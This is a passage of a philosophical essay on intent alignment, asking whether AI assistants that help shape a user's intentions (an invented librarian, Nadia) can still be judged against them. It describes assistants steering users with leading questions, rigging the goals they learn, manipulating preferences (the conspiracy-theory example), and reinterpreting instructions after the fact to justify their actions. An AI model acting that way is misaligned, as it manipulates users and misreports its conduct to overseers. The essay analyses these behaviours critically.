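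Users corrected the AI in 18% of their turns, for instance by explaining that they had meant JavaScript, not Python. In the conversations between people, the figure was 3%. Someone who makes such a correction presumably had a definite intention that the AI got wrong, as in Christiano's example of the oranges. So users often do know what they mean before the AI responds. When a user makes no correction, the transcript doesn't show whether the AI understood her or whether she had no view and accepted what it gave her.

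Shaikh and colleagues also compiled 1,740 requests, some clear and some badly underspecified, and tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on a held-out portion. The models nearly always responded correctly when no question was needed, but when a question was appropriate, they asked one about 2% of the time. Newer models may do better. The score of one of the older models rose to 54% when a second model predicted which requests needed a question and added an instruction to ask it, compared with an average of 23% for the models without this help.

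These results show how often an AI has the opportunity to settle an open question for a user, but not how often it does so, because the researchers didn't find out which users had already made up their minds.

### What would an experiment have to vary?

None of this shows co-constitution, the claim that the interlocutor is part of what gives an intention its content. In the experiments on writing and vocabulary, people given different words came to think or speak differently, an effect that a leaflet can also have. Showing co-constitution would require keeping the words the same while varying the interlocutor. The study of Claude's users made no such comparison, since it observed conversations as they happened.

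If two interlocutors say exactly the same things and nobody can tell them apart, people will behave the same way with both. Researchers therefore have to find something on which the two *would* have differed, and then observe how people respond when they learn of the difference.

Suppose researchers have several hundred people each spend a month planning a small reading room with an AI assistant, and each person tells it to keep the room for local people. The researchers first need to know whether this leaves the case of commuting students undecided. Asking the participants could make them decide, so the researchers ask a separate random sample instead. Half of the sample answer "Should these students be let in?" and half answer "Should these students be kept out?" If 70% of the first half would let the students in but only 45% of the second half would, then at least 25% of people would have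 answered differently if asked the other question, so the matter was probably open for them.

Each participant is then randomly assigned draft rules that either include or exclude the students. A month later, without the assistant, she decides which applicants on a list may use the room. If most participants follow the draft they received, and few objected to it at the time, the drafts have settled a question that many of them had left undecided. This would be better evidence of that effect than any of the studies above provides, but the drafts might still be only a cause of what the participants came to intend.

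The last stage concerns students who take all their courses online. Half of the participants have been using a version of the assistant that would count these students as local, and the other half a version that wouldn't. The versions are otherwise identical, and online students never come up during the month, so the difference doesn't affect anything participants see in that time. Each participant decides whether an online student is local and then learns what her own assistant would have decided. If they disagree, she says either that she misapplied her own rule or that she and the assistant use "local" differently.

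If she thinks she misapplied her rule, this is some evidence that she had been deferring to the assistant. Her intention would then have depended on which version of the assistant she had, as Nadia's did when she meant to repair whichever books the assistant would call foxed. If she thinks she and the assistant use the word differently, the rule is her own, even if the assistant gave it to her.

She might also say she was wrong out of politeness, or because she had changed her mind. Some participants should therefore hear the same verdict from a stranger who had no part in the planning. If they say they were wrong as often as the others do, they are easily swayed, and the month with the assistant is not the cause.

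## Does an AI's part in fixing intentions make intent alignment circular?

No experiment has yet shown that an AI helps to constitute anyone's intentions, and the cases of Nadia and her assistant mostly suggest that it only causes them. But suppose that all four premises of the argument about AI are true. The content of a principal's intention then depends on three things:

c = f(P, W, A)

Here c is the content, P is everything about the person (including what she has seen, heard and read), W is the world around her, and A is the AI.

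Christiano's definition of intent alignment is still in use, for example in *You Are What You Eat* (2025). If g(A) is what the AI is aiming at, then the AI is aligned when g(A) = c, which now means:

g(A) = f(P, W, A)

The AI appears on both sides of the definition, but the definition isn't strictly circular. A definition is circular if we can't apply it without already knowing what it applies to. Here we could work out what Nadia intends and what the AI is aiming at without first deciding whether the AI is aligned. The problem is that several AIs might each meet the condition, because each has helped to produce the intention it then serves.

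A guessing game shows when this matters. A player has to name the number that a machine is about to print.

- If the machine always prints 7, only 7 is right.
- If it prints whatever number she names, every answer is right.
- If it prints half her number plus 5, only 10 is right, because 10/2 + 5 = 10.

With the "half plus 5" machine, the printed number depends on the player's answer, but she can still get it wrong. So c's dependence on the AI doesn't by itself make alignment empty. On AXRP, Christiano described a typical misaligned AI as one that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. That AI still fails the condition, unless it can get people to want the paperclips too. But an instruction like "Keep the reading room for local people" may be closer to the machine that prints whatever number the player names.

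### Three assistants and one instruction

In an invented example, Nadia has made 20 remarks and decisions that bear on who counts as local. The definition "residents" fits 18 of them, and "residents and students" also fits 18. She once complained that students took all the seats, but she also once counted them as local in a grant application. "Residents and local workers" fits only 15. Nadia has refused a library card three times to someone who works in the town but lives elsewhere.

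Three assistants each adopt one of these readings, so we can call them the residents, students and workers assistants. Each has ten further exchanges with Nadia, in which it drafts rules and sorts applications according to its reading, and she goes along with this. In each case, all ten exchanges fit the reading the assistant adopted, and each rival reading fits only one of the ten.

| Reading of "local" | First 20 items | All 30, with the residents assistant | All 30, with the students assistant | All 30, with the workers assistant |
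|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 18 | 28 | 19 | 19 |
| Residents and students | 18 | 19 | 28 | 19 |
| Residents and local workers | 15 | 16 | 16 | 25 |

For simplicity, suppose Nadia intends whichever reading fits most of the record. (Real interpretation involves more than counting decisions, since some reveal more than others.) Each assistant now aims at the reading that fits best, so all three count as aligned.

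But the residents assistant and the students assistant only broke a tie. No other reading was better than the one each chose, so they didn't override anything Nadia had settled. The workers assistant displaced two better readings. Its reading started three points behind them, but after five exchanges it had 20 points and neither rival could have had more than 19.

The final totals can't show this difference, because they don't depend on the order of the items. Suppose Nadia had made the ten remarks that favour local workers before she had an assistant, and the other 20 afterwards. The workers reading would have led almost from the start and still finished with 25 points to its rivals' 19. An assistant that then adopted this reading would simply have understood her correctly.

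The workers assistant's lower score, 25 out of 30 instead of 28, is not reliable evidence of what happened, because people can be inconsistent without help from an AI. The gap also shrinks as more exchanges fit the adopted reading. If 100 further exchanges had fitted it instead of ten, the workers assistant would have scored 115 out of 120, or 96%, and the other two 118, or 98%.

This doesn't mean that the workers assistant did anything wrong. The totals would be the same whether it pointed out that local employers pay much of the tax that funds the library, and Nadia changed her mind for that reason, or it asked her ten leading questions at the end of a long day.

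Christiano's definition is a better test than the final totals, because it concerns what the AI is trying to do throughout. On the *de dicto* reading, the workers assistant may have been trying to do what Nadia wanted and misjudged what that was, like the assistant that bought apples for someone who preferred oranges. But the workers assistant's misjudgment later became correct, as if buying the apples had made that person prefer them.

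The case is different if the assistant pushes the workers reading because it makes the rules simpler. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano says that an aligned AI would also be trying to do what H wants when it clarifies H's preferences. If Nadia wants her assistant to ask her and not steer her, one that steers her is misaligned, whatever the final score. But she may never have considered how it should settle such questions. Then her wishes about that are open too, and the assistant could help to fix them, perhaps by offering to use its own judgement and getting a quick yes.

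Even breaking a tie between possible intentions isn't always harmless. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) considers AI systems that learn their goals while acting. It calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on the environment, so the AI can discover it but not change it. It calls a process unriggable if the AI can't steer the result towards the goal it would prefer.

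If c depends on the AI, then learning what Nadia intends can't be uninfluenceable, but it might still be unriggable. An assistant that settled the tie with a fair coin toss would affect the outcome but couldn't control which way it went. If the residents assistant chose its reading because rules for residents are the easiest to enforce, it rigged the outcome, even though it displaced nothing better. An AI that can rig what it learns may even take actions certain to be worse on every target it is considering. For example, it might close the reading room for a week to get Nadia to accept an easy rule, although she wants the room open on every reading of "local".

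### Can the AI break terms that it helped to set?

One reply to the worry about circularity is that people often help to set standards that they then fail to meet. Suppose that Nadia wants ten new shelves and a carpenter talks her into ordering twelve. He helped to set the terms of their contract, since she might have ordered ten from a different carpenter, but he still breaches it if he delivers only ten.

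The same could be true of the assistant that helped to make Nadia's intention include the commuting students. If it turns one of them away next month, it fails to do what she intends. Verheggen distinguishes setting a standard from meeting it, so the assistant may help to determine what "local" requires without deciding whether it has done what is required.

This reply shows that an AI can be misaligned with an intention it helped to fix, but it leaves open whether the AI played its part decently. A contract that someone signs at gunpoint also has terms that the other party could break, but we wouldn't judge the agreement only by whether he kept them. Similarly, the workers assistant could keep perfectly to its reading from the sixth exchange onwards and still have helped to fix the intention in an objectionable way.

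Work on AI already makes the comparison with contracts. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes alignment as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates authority to an agent who may not act in her best interests. It traces several approaches to AI design to this idea, including one based on incomplete contracts, which don't provide for everything that might happen. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that stating a goal incompletely can have bad results, particularly when an agent meets situations its designers didn't foresee.

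Both works assume that the principal has a true objective and that the instructions fail to capture it. But Nadia's instruction was incomplete because her intention was incomplete, so better wording wouldn't have captured anything more. When a contract between two people has a gap, they can renegotiate or ask a court to fill it. In Nadia's case, the AI carrying out the instruction also proposes how to fill the gap, and she may not notice the gap at all.

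### Does the dependence affect only open cases?

Another reply is that the AI's influence on c may be narrower than the formula suggests. On all three readings of "local", residents get in and passing tourists don't. If f gives these answers whatever the AI is like, then an assistant that turned residents away would be misaligned by a standard it had no part in setting. Only the cases where the readings disagree would depend on the assistant, so most of intent alignment would remain independent of the AI.

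This fits the principle of charity, since no interpreter could make sense of Nadia while ignoring most of what she says and does. It also gives the right result for the workers assistant at the time the assistant first adopted its reading. The record supported the other two readings by 18 to 15, so it wasn't an open question whether "local" included people who only worked in the town, and the assistant was aiming at something Nadia didn't intend.

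But the reply doesn't stop the record from changing. To describe this, we have to add dates to the formula:

cₜ = f(Pₜ, Wₜ, Aₜ)

The reply limits what the assistant contributes directly through A, but not how it changes P by talking to Nadia, which is how the workers assistant succeeded. A human colleague could have changed P in the same way without being part of what makes her intention the one it is. So the three assistants raise a problem for anyone who judges alignment by the final state, even if Davidson was wrong about interpreters.

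Open cases may also be where an AI has the most influence on P. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If Nadia approves a draft that includes the students, the approval itself may strengthen her preference for including them. This would help explain how a tie at 18 could turn into a lead of nine.

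### An assistant that reinterprets after it acts

Suppose a fourth assistant acts first and interprets Nadia afterwards. On Monday the reading room is full, so it turns away a commuting student and explains that Nadia wanted the room for residents. On Tuesday the room is half empty, so it lets a commuting student in and explains that she wanted the room for people with ties to the town. Nadia accepts both explanations. Whatever the assistant does, its next interpretation makes that action the right one.

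If a carpenter delivered ten shelves and then changed "twelve" to "ten" in the contract, his work would match the new wording, but nobody would accept that as a defence. A contract can bind him only if its terms are settled before he performs it and stay settled afterwards. The contract reply therefore doesn't cover the fourth assistant, which never commits itself to terms that it could break.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, raises the opposite worry. "Intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. If we don't fix the relevant intention independently of the outcome, he argues, we can describe almost any harmful result as unintended. In one example, an AI in the year 2000 invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its users might have wanted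 exactly this, but if Transformers later did severe harm, someone who judged only by results would have to call the AI misaligned. With the fourth assistant, judging in hindsight favours the AI, because almost any act can turn out to have been intended. Großmann draws a comparison with negligence law, where courts judge people by what they could have known at the time, and concludes that we should assess alignment against a target fixed in advance.

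Verheggen's distinction also counts against the fourth assistant. To help set a standard, it would have to help produce something that could later show it was wrong. If every act passes, the assistant hasn't set a standard for "local", so it hasn't helped to fix what Nadia intends. The invented figures lead to the same result. If five of the ten exchanges fit only "residents" and the other five fit only "residents and students", the two readings are still tied, at 23 out of 30 each, and the assistant was wrong each time it claimed to have done what she intended.

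The reply about open cases handles this example less well. Whether to let commuting students in was an open question on both days, so neither act went against anything Nadia had settled. The reply therefore gives no reason to object to the assistant's inconsistency, but the student it turned away on Monday might have a reason to object.

An assistant could also overturn a settled case gradually, by deciding a series of open ones. It first counts the college's students as local, then people who take evening classes there, then people who come for a single lecture. Finally, it lets in a tourist who is going to a public lecture that afternoon. Each step concerns a case that the previous step left open, but Nadia's original instruction excluded passing tourists. We can see the error only by comparing the last step with what was settled at the beginning, not just with the step before.

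An assistant can legitimately reinterpret an instruction after acting on it. If Nadia sees the student leave on Monday and says that this isn't what she wanted, the assistant should revise its reading, and on the revised reading, what it did on Monday was a mistake. If an assistant's new readings sometimes imply that its past actions were mistakes, those readings depend at least partly on something other than those actions.

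### When an AI can influence preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a closely related problem without relying on Davidson. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, they describe a woman named Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow, and the choice is even harder if the assistant has learned that it can make her more satisfied in the long run by soothing her worries about her health.

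Their model extends the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward at each step. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, which represents how she evaluates each step, and the AI's actions can change θ.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone. At first, Bob values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once the AI has shown him some, he values seeing more at 100. Over two steps, leaving him alone totals 20, and showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100. So an AI that maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations at each moment will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps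 ahead.

Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges. Many people would object to what happens to Bob but approve of Diana's case, so the numbers alone may not determine what the AI should do. The same is true of a score of 25 to 19 for the workers reading, which could result from good reasons or from leading questions.

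The paper compares eight ways to decide which of a person's evaluations should count. Four of them show what would happen with Nadia:

- If her evaluations at the end count, all three assistants pass. The paper regards the usual method of training chatbots on human feedback as similar to this, because people judge responses after seeing them.
- If her evaluations at the start count, the workers assistant fails. But an AI that always went by her original view could hold her to it even after she had good reason to change it. This also gives no answer about the students, since she had no view about them.
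- If we use the evaluations she would have had without the AI, the answer may depend on who else she would have talked to. A colleague's choice of words could have tipped her either way.
- The AI could act only if every version of Nadia that it might bring about would think the result at least as good as if it had done nothing. A Nadia who wants only residents and a Nadia who wants students too would disagree about letting students in, so the assistant might have to leave the question alone.

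Carroll and colleagues proposed the last of these themselves, with a further rule for choosing among the policies that pass. They acknowledge that doing nothing may often be the only policy that passes, as it is in Bob's case. Kanwal and Tran make the same criticism.

Bob has a definite evaluation of conspiracy theories before the AI does anything, whereas Nadia had no view about the students for the AI to change. The model can't easily represent this difference, because every reward function in it assigns a number to every step. Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would produce if applied to her at that moment. Applied to Nadia, such a method would produce a number for letting students in, but the number might reflect the method more than it reflected her. According to Kanwal and Tran, people express different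 preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them.

The model also measures an AI's influence by comparing how the person's evaluations change when the AI acts with how they would have changed if it had done nothing. This is a sensible way to measure causal influence, but it doesn't test for co-constitution, because the words that reach Nadia would change too. If the four premises are true, an assistant that did nothing might also leave her with no intention about the students, so there would be nothing to compare her later intention with.

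### Asking the person afterwards

Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when an AI's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later judge it. Kanwal and Tran argue that alignment should mainly be about governing this kind of influence. In their view, it is unrealistic to stop AI systems from influencing what people want, and an AI could satisfy people's preferences either by respecting their agency or by shaping those preferences.

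Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how an AI may change a person. One concerns conflict among her wants, goals, commitments and values. Another, which they call reflective endorsement, concerns how dissatisfied she would be if she looked back on what happened from her final state of mind. The workers assistant could easily pass this test, because it helped to produce Nadia's final state of mind. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, which the assistant might have violated if it had used leading questions. They can call for such limits because they ultimately judge an AI by the person's true well-being, which they don't reduce to satisfying her preferences. Intent alignment can't use that standard and still be about what people intend, since people can intend things that are bad for them.

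The forum post *AI that represents you can't be neutral* claims that only the person an AI represents can verify whether it has interpreted her accurately. If Nadia checked the workers assistant's reading after the ten exchanges, she would probably confirm it. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with periodically relearning someone's preferences, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

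The same post suggests testing an AI's account of a person by how well it predicts the second half of her autobiography from the first. The post's example is the autobiography of Yukichi Fukuzawa, a leading figure in Japan's modernisation. The test is reasonable for him because no AI influenced what he wrote. But if the workers assistant predicted Nadia's next ten decisions from her first 20, it could be right every time because it helped bring about those decisions.

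Comparing Nadia with other people may not reveal the influence either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a system's recommendations get into the data that later systems learn from, so that its users become more alike. If most librarians planned their reading rooms with the workers assistant, many of them might come to count people who work in the town as local. Someone who surveyed them about what they normally mean by "local" would then conclude that the assistant had understood Nadia correctly.

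## What independent standard could a definition of intent alignment use?

The residents, students and workers assistants all ended up aiming at what Nadia then intended, but only the workers assistant had to displace better readings to do so. To distinguish such cases, a definition needs a standard that an assistant can't meet simply by changing Nadia's mind. It could come from her earlier intentions, someone else's reading of her, rules about how an AI may settle open questions, or something other than her intentions.

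### Her earlier intentions

*An AI is aligned with a person on a question if it is trying to do what she intended on that question just before the AI first took part in settling it.*

The workers assistant fails, however pleased Nadia is with it later, because its reading was less well supported than the other two when it started. The residents and students assistants both pass in the cases of residents and passing tourists. The definition doesn't settle the case of commuting students, so we can't use it to fault an assistant that chose its reading for its own convenience. Großmann's proposal to judge an AI by a target fixed in advance has the same limit.

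Earlier intentions seem most worth protecting when an AI encourages someone to do something terrible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that people may come to want things they would not have endorsed beforehand. It describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19 when he approached the Queen's residence in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill her. An AI companion called Sarai had urged him on. To count as aligned with his latest intentions, an AI would have had to help him. But if Chail had already formed the plan before he discussed it with Sarai, his earlier intentions would have been no better.

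An AI that follows someone's earlier wishes can still change him for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet. With the AI's encouragement he becomes one and hates it, but the AI keeps him at it because it counts only his original ambition. In another of their cases, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences. If he later loses interest by chance, the AI shows him conspiracy theories until he wants them again.

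Bob's case shows that the choice of starting point matters a lot. Nadia has planned the library with an AI for two years, so the AI may already have influenced what she intended last week. A child who learned her first words from an AI has no earlier period before its influence to use as a starting point.

Kanwal and Tran propose a more flexible limit. They compare the preferences a person is likely to have with the AI to those she would be likely to have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δₜ is the distance between the two at time t, they require:

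Δₜ ≤ δ at every step, and Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

The first limit prevents sudden shifts, and the second restricts the total. Suppose the workers assistant's argument about local taxes moves Nadia 2 units from the baseline, and she keeps her new view for ten steps. The 2 units count at every step, so the total is 20, although the assistant influenced her only once. Ten leading questions could produce the same figures, so these limits can't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

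In defence of using earlier intentions, one could argue that the standard shouldn't cover commuting students. Nadia intended nothing about them, and a definition of *intent* alignment shouldn't imply that she did. The standard is also fairly easy to check, because she can write down what she wants before she opens the assistant.

### An ideal interpreter's verdict

*An AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what an ideal interpreter, with all the relevant evidence about her, would say she intends.*

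An ideal interpreter would notice if Nadia had approved ten drafts without taking them in and was still refusing library cards to people who only work in the town. But if her dispositions have really changed, the interpreter has to report that she now intends to include those people. All three assistants therefore pass once the ten exchanges are over. The interpreter needn't believe what an assistant says about Nadia, but must take into account how the assistant has changed her.

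Before the ten exchanges, the workers assistant fails and the other two readings are tied. Neither a strict nor a lenient version of the definition breaks the tie. The strict version requires an AI to aim at something that every acceptable interpretation supports, so neither admitting the students nor turning them away would count as doing what Nadia intends. The lenient version requires support from only one acceptable interpretation, so both would count.

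A rule of charity could break it, but someone has to choose the rule. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users generally have goals similar to those of an "average, reasonable human being". This spares Nadia some pointless questions, such as whether she wants chairs in the reading room. But if the assistant applied the assumption to the students, it would answer her open question with most people's view of libraries. Davidson's interpreter uses her own values as the standard, whereas here a company has chosen one for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI treats the assumption as a default that must not override instructions, so it should not change anything Nadia has already decided.

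We could idealise Nadia instead of her interpreter, and ask what she would want if she knew more and thought for longer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider this a partial solution that works when people's preferences change because they learn something. If local employers do pay much of the tax that funds the library, a better-informed Nadia might want to include their staff, in which case the workers assistant would meet this standard. But people's values can also change without them learning anything, and then the standard favours neither the old values nor the new ones. Two equally well-informed versions of Nadia could also disagree about the students.

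The best reason to keep the ideal interpreter is that an assistant can misread Nadia even when she says it has understood her, just as people tell a waiter that everything is fine when it isn't. An ideal interpreter would consider what Nadia does as well as what she tells the assistant, and a human auditor could try to do the same.

### People who know her

*An AI is aligned with a person on a question if it is trying to do what at least four out of five people who know her well would take her to intend, when each has seen her instruction and its background but not the AI's reading.*

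The numbers are arbitrary, but some threshold is necessary because people will disagree. Nadia's colleagues remember the three refused library cards, so they would probably reject the workers reading. They might split three to two on commuting students, in which case the definition would not determine whether the other two assistants are aligned.

After the ten exchanges, the result could depend on whether Nadia has told anyone else that she changed her mind. The assistant's record also doesn't show whether she calls people who work in the town "local" when she talks to her colleagues, but they could check this. If she does so only with the assistant, she may just be humouring it.

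Suppose each of the five has an 80% chance of reading Nadia correctly on a question she has settled, and their mistakes are independent. A majority will then be right about 94% of the time. If all five get their reading from one assistant that is right 80% of the time, the majority will also be right only 80% of the time. So this standard becomes weaker as more of Nadia's colleagues plan their own work with the same AI.

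A worse difficulty is that the people who know Nadia don't know everything she intends. Suppose she has told only the assistant that she plans to resign in the spring. Her colleagues would say she intends to stay, so by their judgment an assistant that helped with her resignation letter would be misaligned. She therefore has to be able to overrule them, but then the assistant could also persuade her to do that.

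Still, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing preferences. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right baseline for an educational AI. Similarly, even if Nadia's colleagues can't agree on what she meant by "local", they could probably agree on whether a good human assistant would have asked her before drafting any rules.

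### Rules for settling open questions

*An AI is aligned with a person if it tries to do what she intends where she has settled the matter and, where she hasn't, tells her so, presents the main alternatives fairly, and acts on her answer only if it has not engineered that answer.*

All three assistants fail. The residents and students assistants drafted rules without telling Nadia that she had anything to decide, and the workers assistant went against something she had settled. But any of them could have passed. The residents assistant could have said that rules for residents are easier to enforce, that the college might object, and that Nadia could postpone the decision. The workers assistant could have followed her existing rule while arguing openly for a different one. This definition distinguishes giving Nadia reasons from asking her leading questions.

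To tell whether an AI engineered an answer, we can ask whether it chose the order or wording of the alternatives because of the answer that choice was likely to produce. An assistant could pass this test by presenting the alternatives in random order. Asking whether Nadia would have answered differently if the alternatives had come in another order is a worse test, because her answer about the students could have gone either way depending on the wording. If that disqualified her answer, she might never be able to settle the matter.

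Several of OpenAI's rules fit under this definition:

- When a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give an answer that works on several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate.
- Before acting on its own, the assistant should have an agreed scope. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, before it books anything.
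- The assistant must keep to that scope unless the user approves a change. This would rule out the fourth assistant, which reinterpreted "local" to suit whatever it had just done.
- The assistant's own messages have no authority as instructions. Its draft rules would therefore not become Nadia's instructions until she adopted them.

OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. It also recognises that asking too often may get users into the habit of confirming everything. Nadia's approval would then mean very little, even though nobody had tried to engineer it.

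An assistant can't ask about everything. If "local" leaves ten yes-or-no cases open, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. OpenAI wants the agreed scope to resolve the most consequential uncertainties, but which ones those are depends partly on what Nadia cares about. An assistant that asks about students but not about people with second homes has already influenced the rules. Kanwal and Tran recommend that an AI keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants. For example, the assistant could suggest trying a rule for a month before anyone prints permanent cards.

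Despite these problems, the definition has a strong advantage over an ideal interpreter or a panel of colleagues. It gives an AI something to do about an open question while still leaving the answer to Nadia.

### Where help becomes manipulation

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often use "manipulation" to mean influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion, by contrast, uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report adds that researchers disagree about how to separate the two. Endorsement alone can't separate them, because the assistant could get Nadia's endorsement by wearing her down.

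*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts a distinction between coercion, which restricts the alternatives a person could accept, persuasion, which openly appeals to her capacity to deliberate, and manipulation, which covertly undermines her decision-making. In its example, an AI agent nudges someone to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk. If another agent gives the same nudge mainly to meet an insurer's requirements, that may be manipulation.

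Suppose two assistants send Nadia the same words, but only one has a hidden motive. She could form the same intention in both cases, so an assistant's motives may make no difference to *what* she intends. They can still make a difference to whether it manipulated her, but a transcript won't show which assistant had the hidden motive. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) makes hidden motives central to manipulation, which it says involves covertly pursuing an objective that the user hasn't consented to and has no reason to suspect.

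However, an AI with good motives can still manipulate someone. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that persuasion for good ends, such as healthier behaviour, may use manipulative means. Suppose an assistant tells Nadia that it wants her to admit the students, and then invents a complaint from the college to convince her. The assistant has manipulated her, even though it was open about its aim.

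*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) focuses more on the means. It says that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, whereas manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. The word "deliberately" is awkward for an AI, because a model may pick up manipulative strategies from human writing without anyone asking for them. But even an AI that doesn't mean to mislead Nadia can get her to agree on false grounds, and her agreement would then be poor evidence of what she would decide if she knew the facts.

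A rough test combines motives and means. An AI is helping Nadia form an intention if its influence would still work if she learned, before answering, what the AI was aiming for and how it was trying to influence her. The argument about taxes passes if the figures are correct. Ten leading questions at the end of a long day fail, because they would stop working if the AI explained that it was asking them while she was tired. The explanation has to come *before* she answers because, once she has adopted a view, she may keep it even after learning how she came to hold it. The test is imperfect, because a harmless compliment may also lose its effect when someone explains its purpose.

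One of Kanwal and Tran's limits is that an AI should not act in ways expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This would prohibit inflated tax figures but not a selective presentation of true ones. OpenAI's rules go further by counting selective emphasis and omission as ways of steering a user. They also discourage the assistant from making big decisions for people. In one example, a user's feelings have changed, and OpenAI rejects a reply that tells them things are over and it is time to move on. It prefers a reply that asks what was happening when that change began.

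### Interests and agreed norms

The remaining possibility is to give up intentions as the standard and use the person's interests:

*An AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what is best for her.*

If admitting local workers would bring in enough money to save Nadia's job, the workers assistant could pass, even if it got her agreement with leading questions. The residents and students assistants would pass only if their rules were as good for her. This may be a reasonable standard for a guardian, but it allows an AI to override a competent adult's decision. OpenAI wants its models to respect the user's final decision, though they may push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests.

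Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a standard based on social roles:

*An AI is aligned if it is trying to act as the agreed norms for its role require.*

They argue that preferences are a poor target for an AI that helps someone over a long period, because people's preferences change, conflict across contexts and depend on other people. A general-purpose assistant should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant. On their account, a good assistant:

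- doesn't presume to be certain about what a person wants, or assume that what she wants in one context also holds in another;
- leaves hard choices to her and helps her to make them with as much information as possible;
- respects the values behind her requests, and lets them change in acceptable ways without manipulating them;
- respects the values and preferences of other people.

All three assistants fail this standard because they acted as if they knew what Nadia wanted. Unlike her intentions, the last requirement also covers whether the fourth assistant was unfair to the student it turned away.

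Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already train AI systems to follow norms of this kind, though they describe this as learning human preferences. The people who compare a model's answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would want for themselves. If they are right, adopting the standard would partly mean describing current practice more accurately.

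But the standard doesn't remove the original problem, because an assistant can respect Nadia's values only if there is some answer to what they are. Someone also has to decide on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in them to negotiate and agree, but at present developers write their own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and the company uses it in training. It acknowledges external reviewers, but inviting comments is not the same as reaching an agreement. It also lists several Claude models as authors, so a standard based on norms may not be entirely independent of AI either, though the list doesn't show how much the models influenced the text.

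Norms for a role do have the advantage of being much harder for a single AI to change. A solicitor has duties to her clients before she meets any of them, and she can't alter those duties by winning a client over. Similarly, the workers assistant changed Nadia's mind in ten exchanges, but that didn't change what people expect of an assistant.

### If Davidson was wrong

Someone who rejects Davidson's argument could still use any of these definitions, since an AI that only causes people's intentions can displace good ones. But the roles of the ideal interpreter and Nadia's colleagues would change. If a fact about Nadia's brain could settle whether she had meant to include the students, the ideal interpreter's task would be more like looking for that fact with a scanner, and some apparent ties between interpretations might have an answer.

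Nadia's colleagues would simply be witnesses to what she intends. For a follower of Davidson they may be more than witnesses, because she may have settled what she means by "local" partly by talking with them. The rules for open questions require the least philosophical agreement, because they apply whenever someone hasn't made up her mind, and nobody in this dispute denies that this happens.
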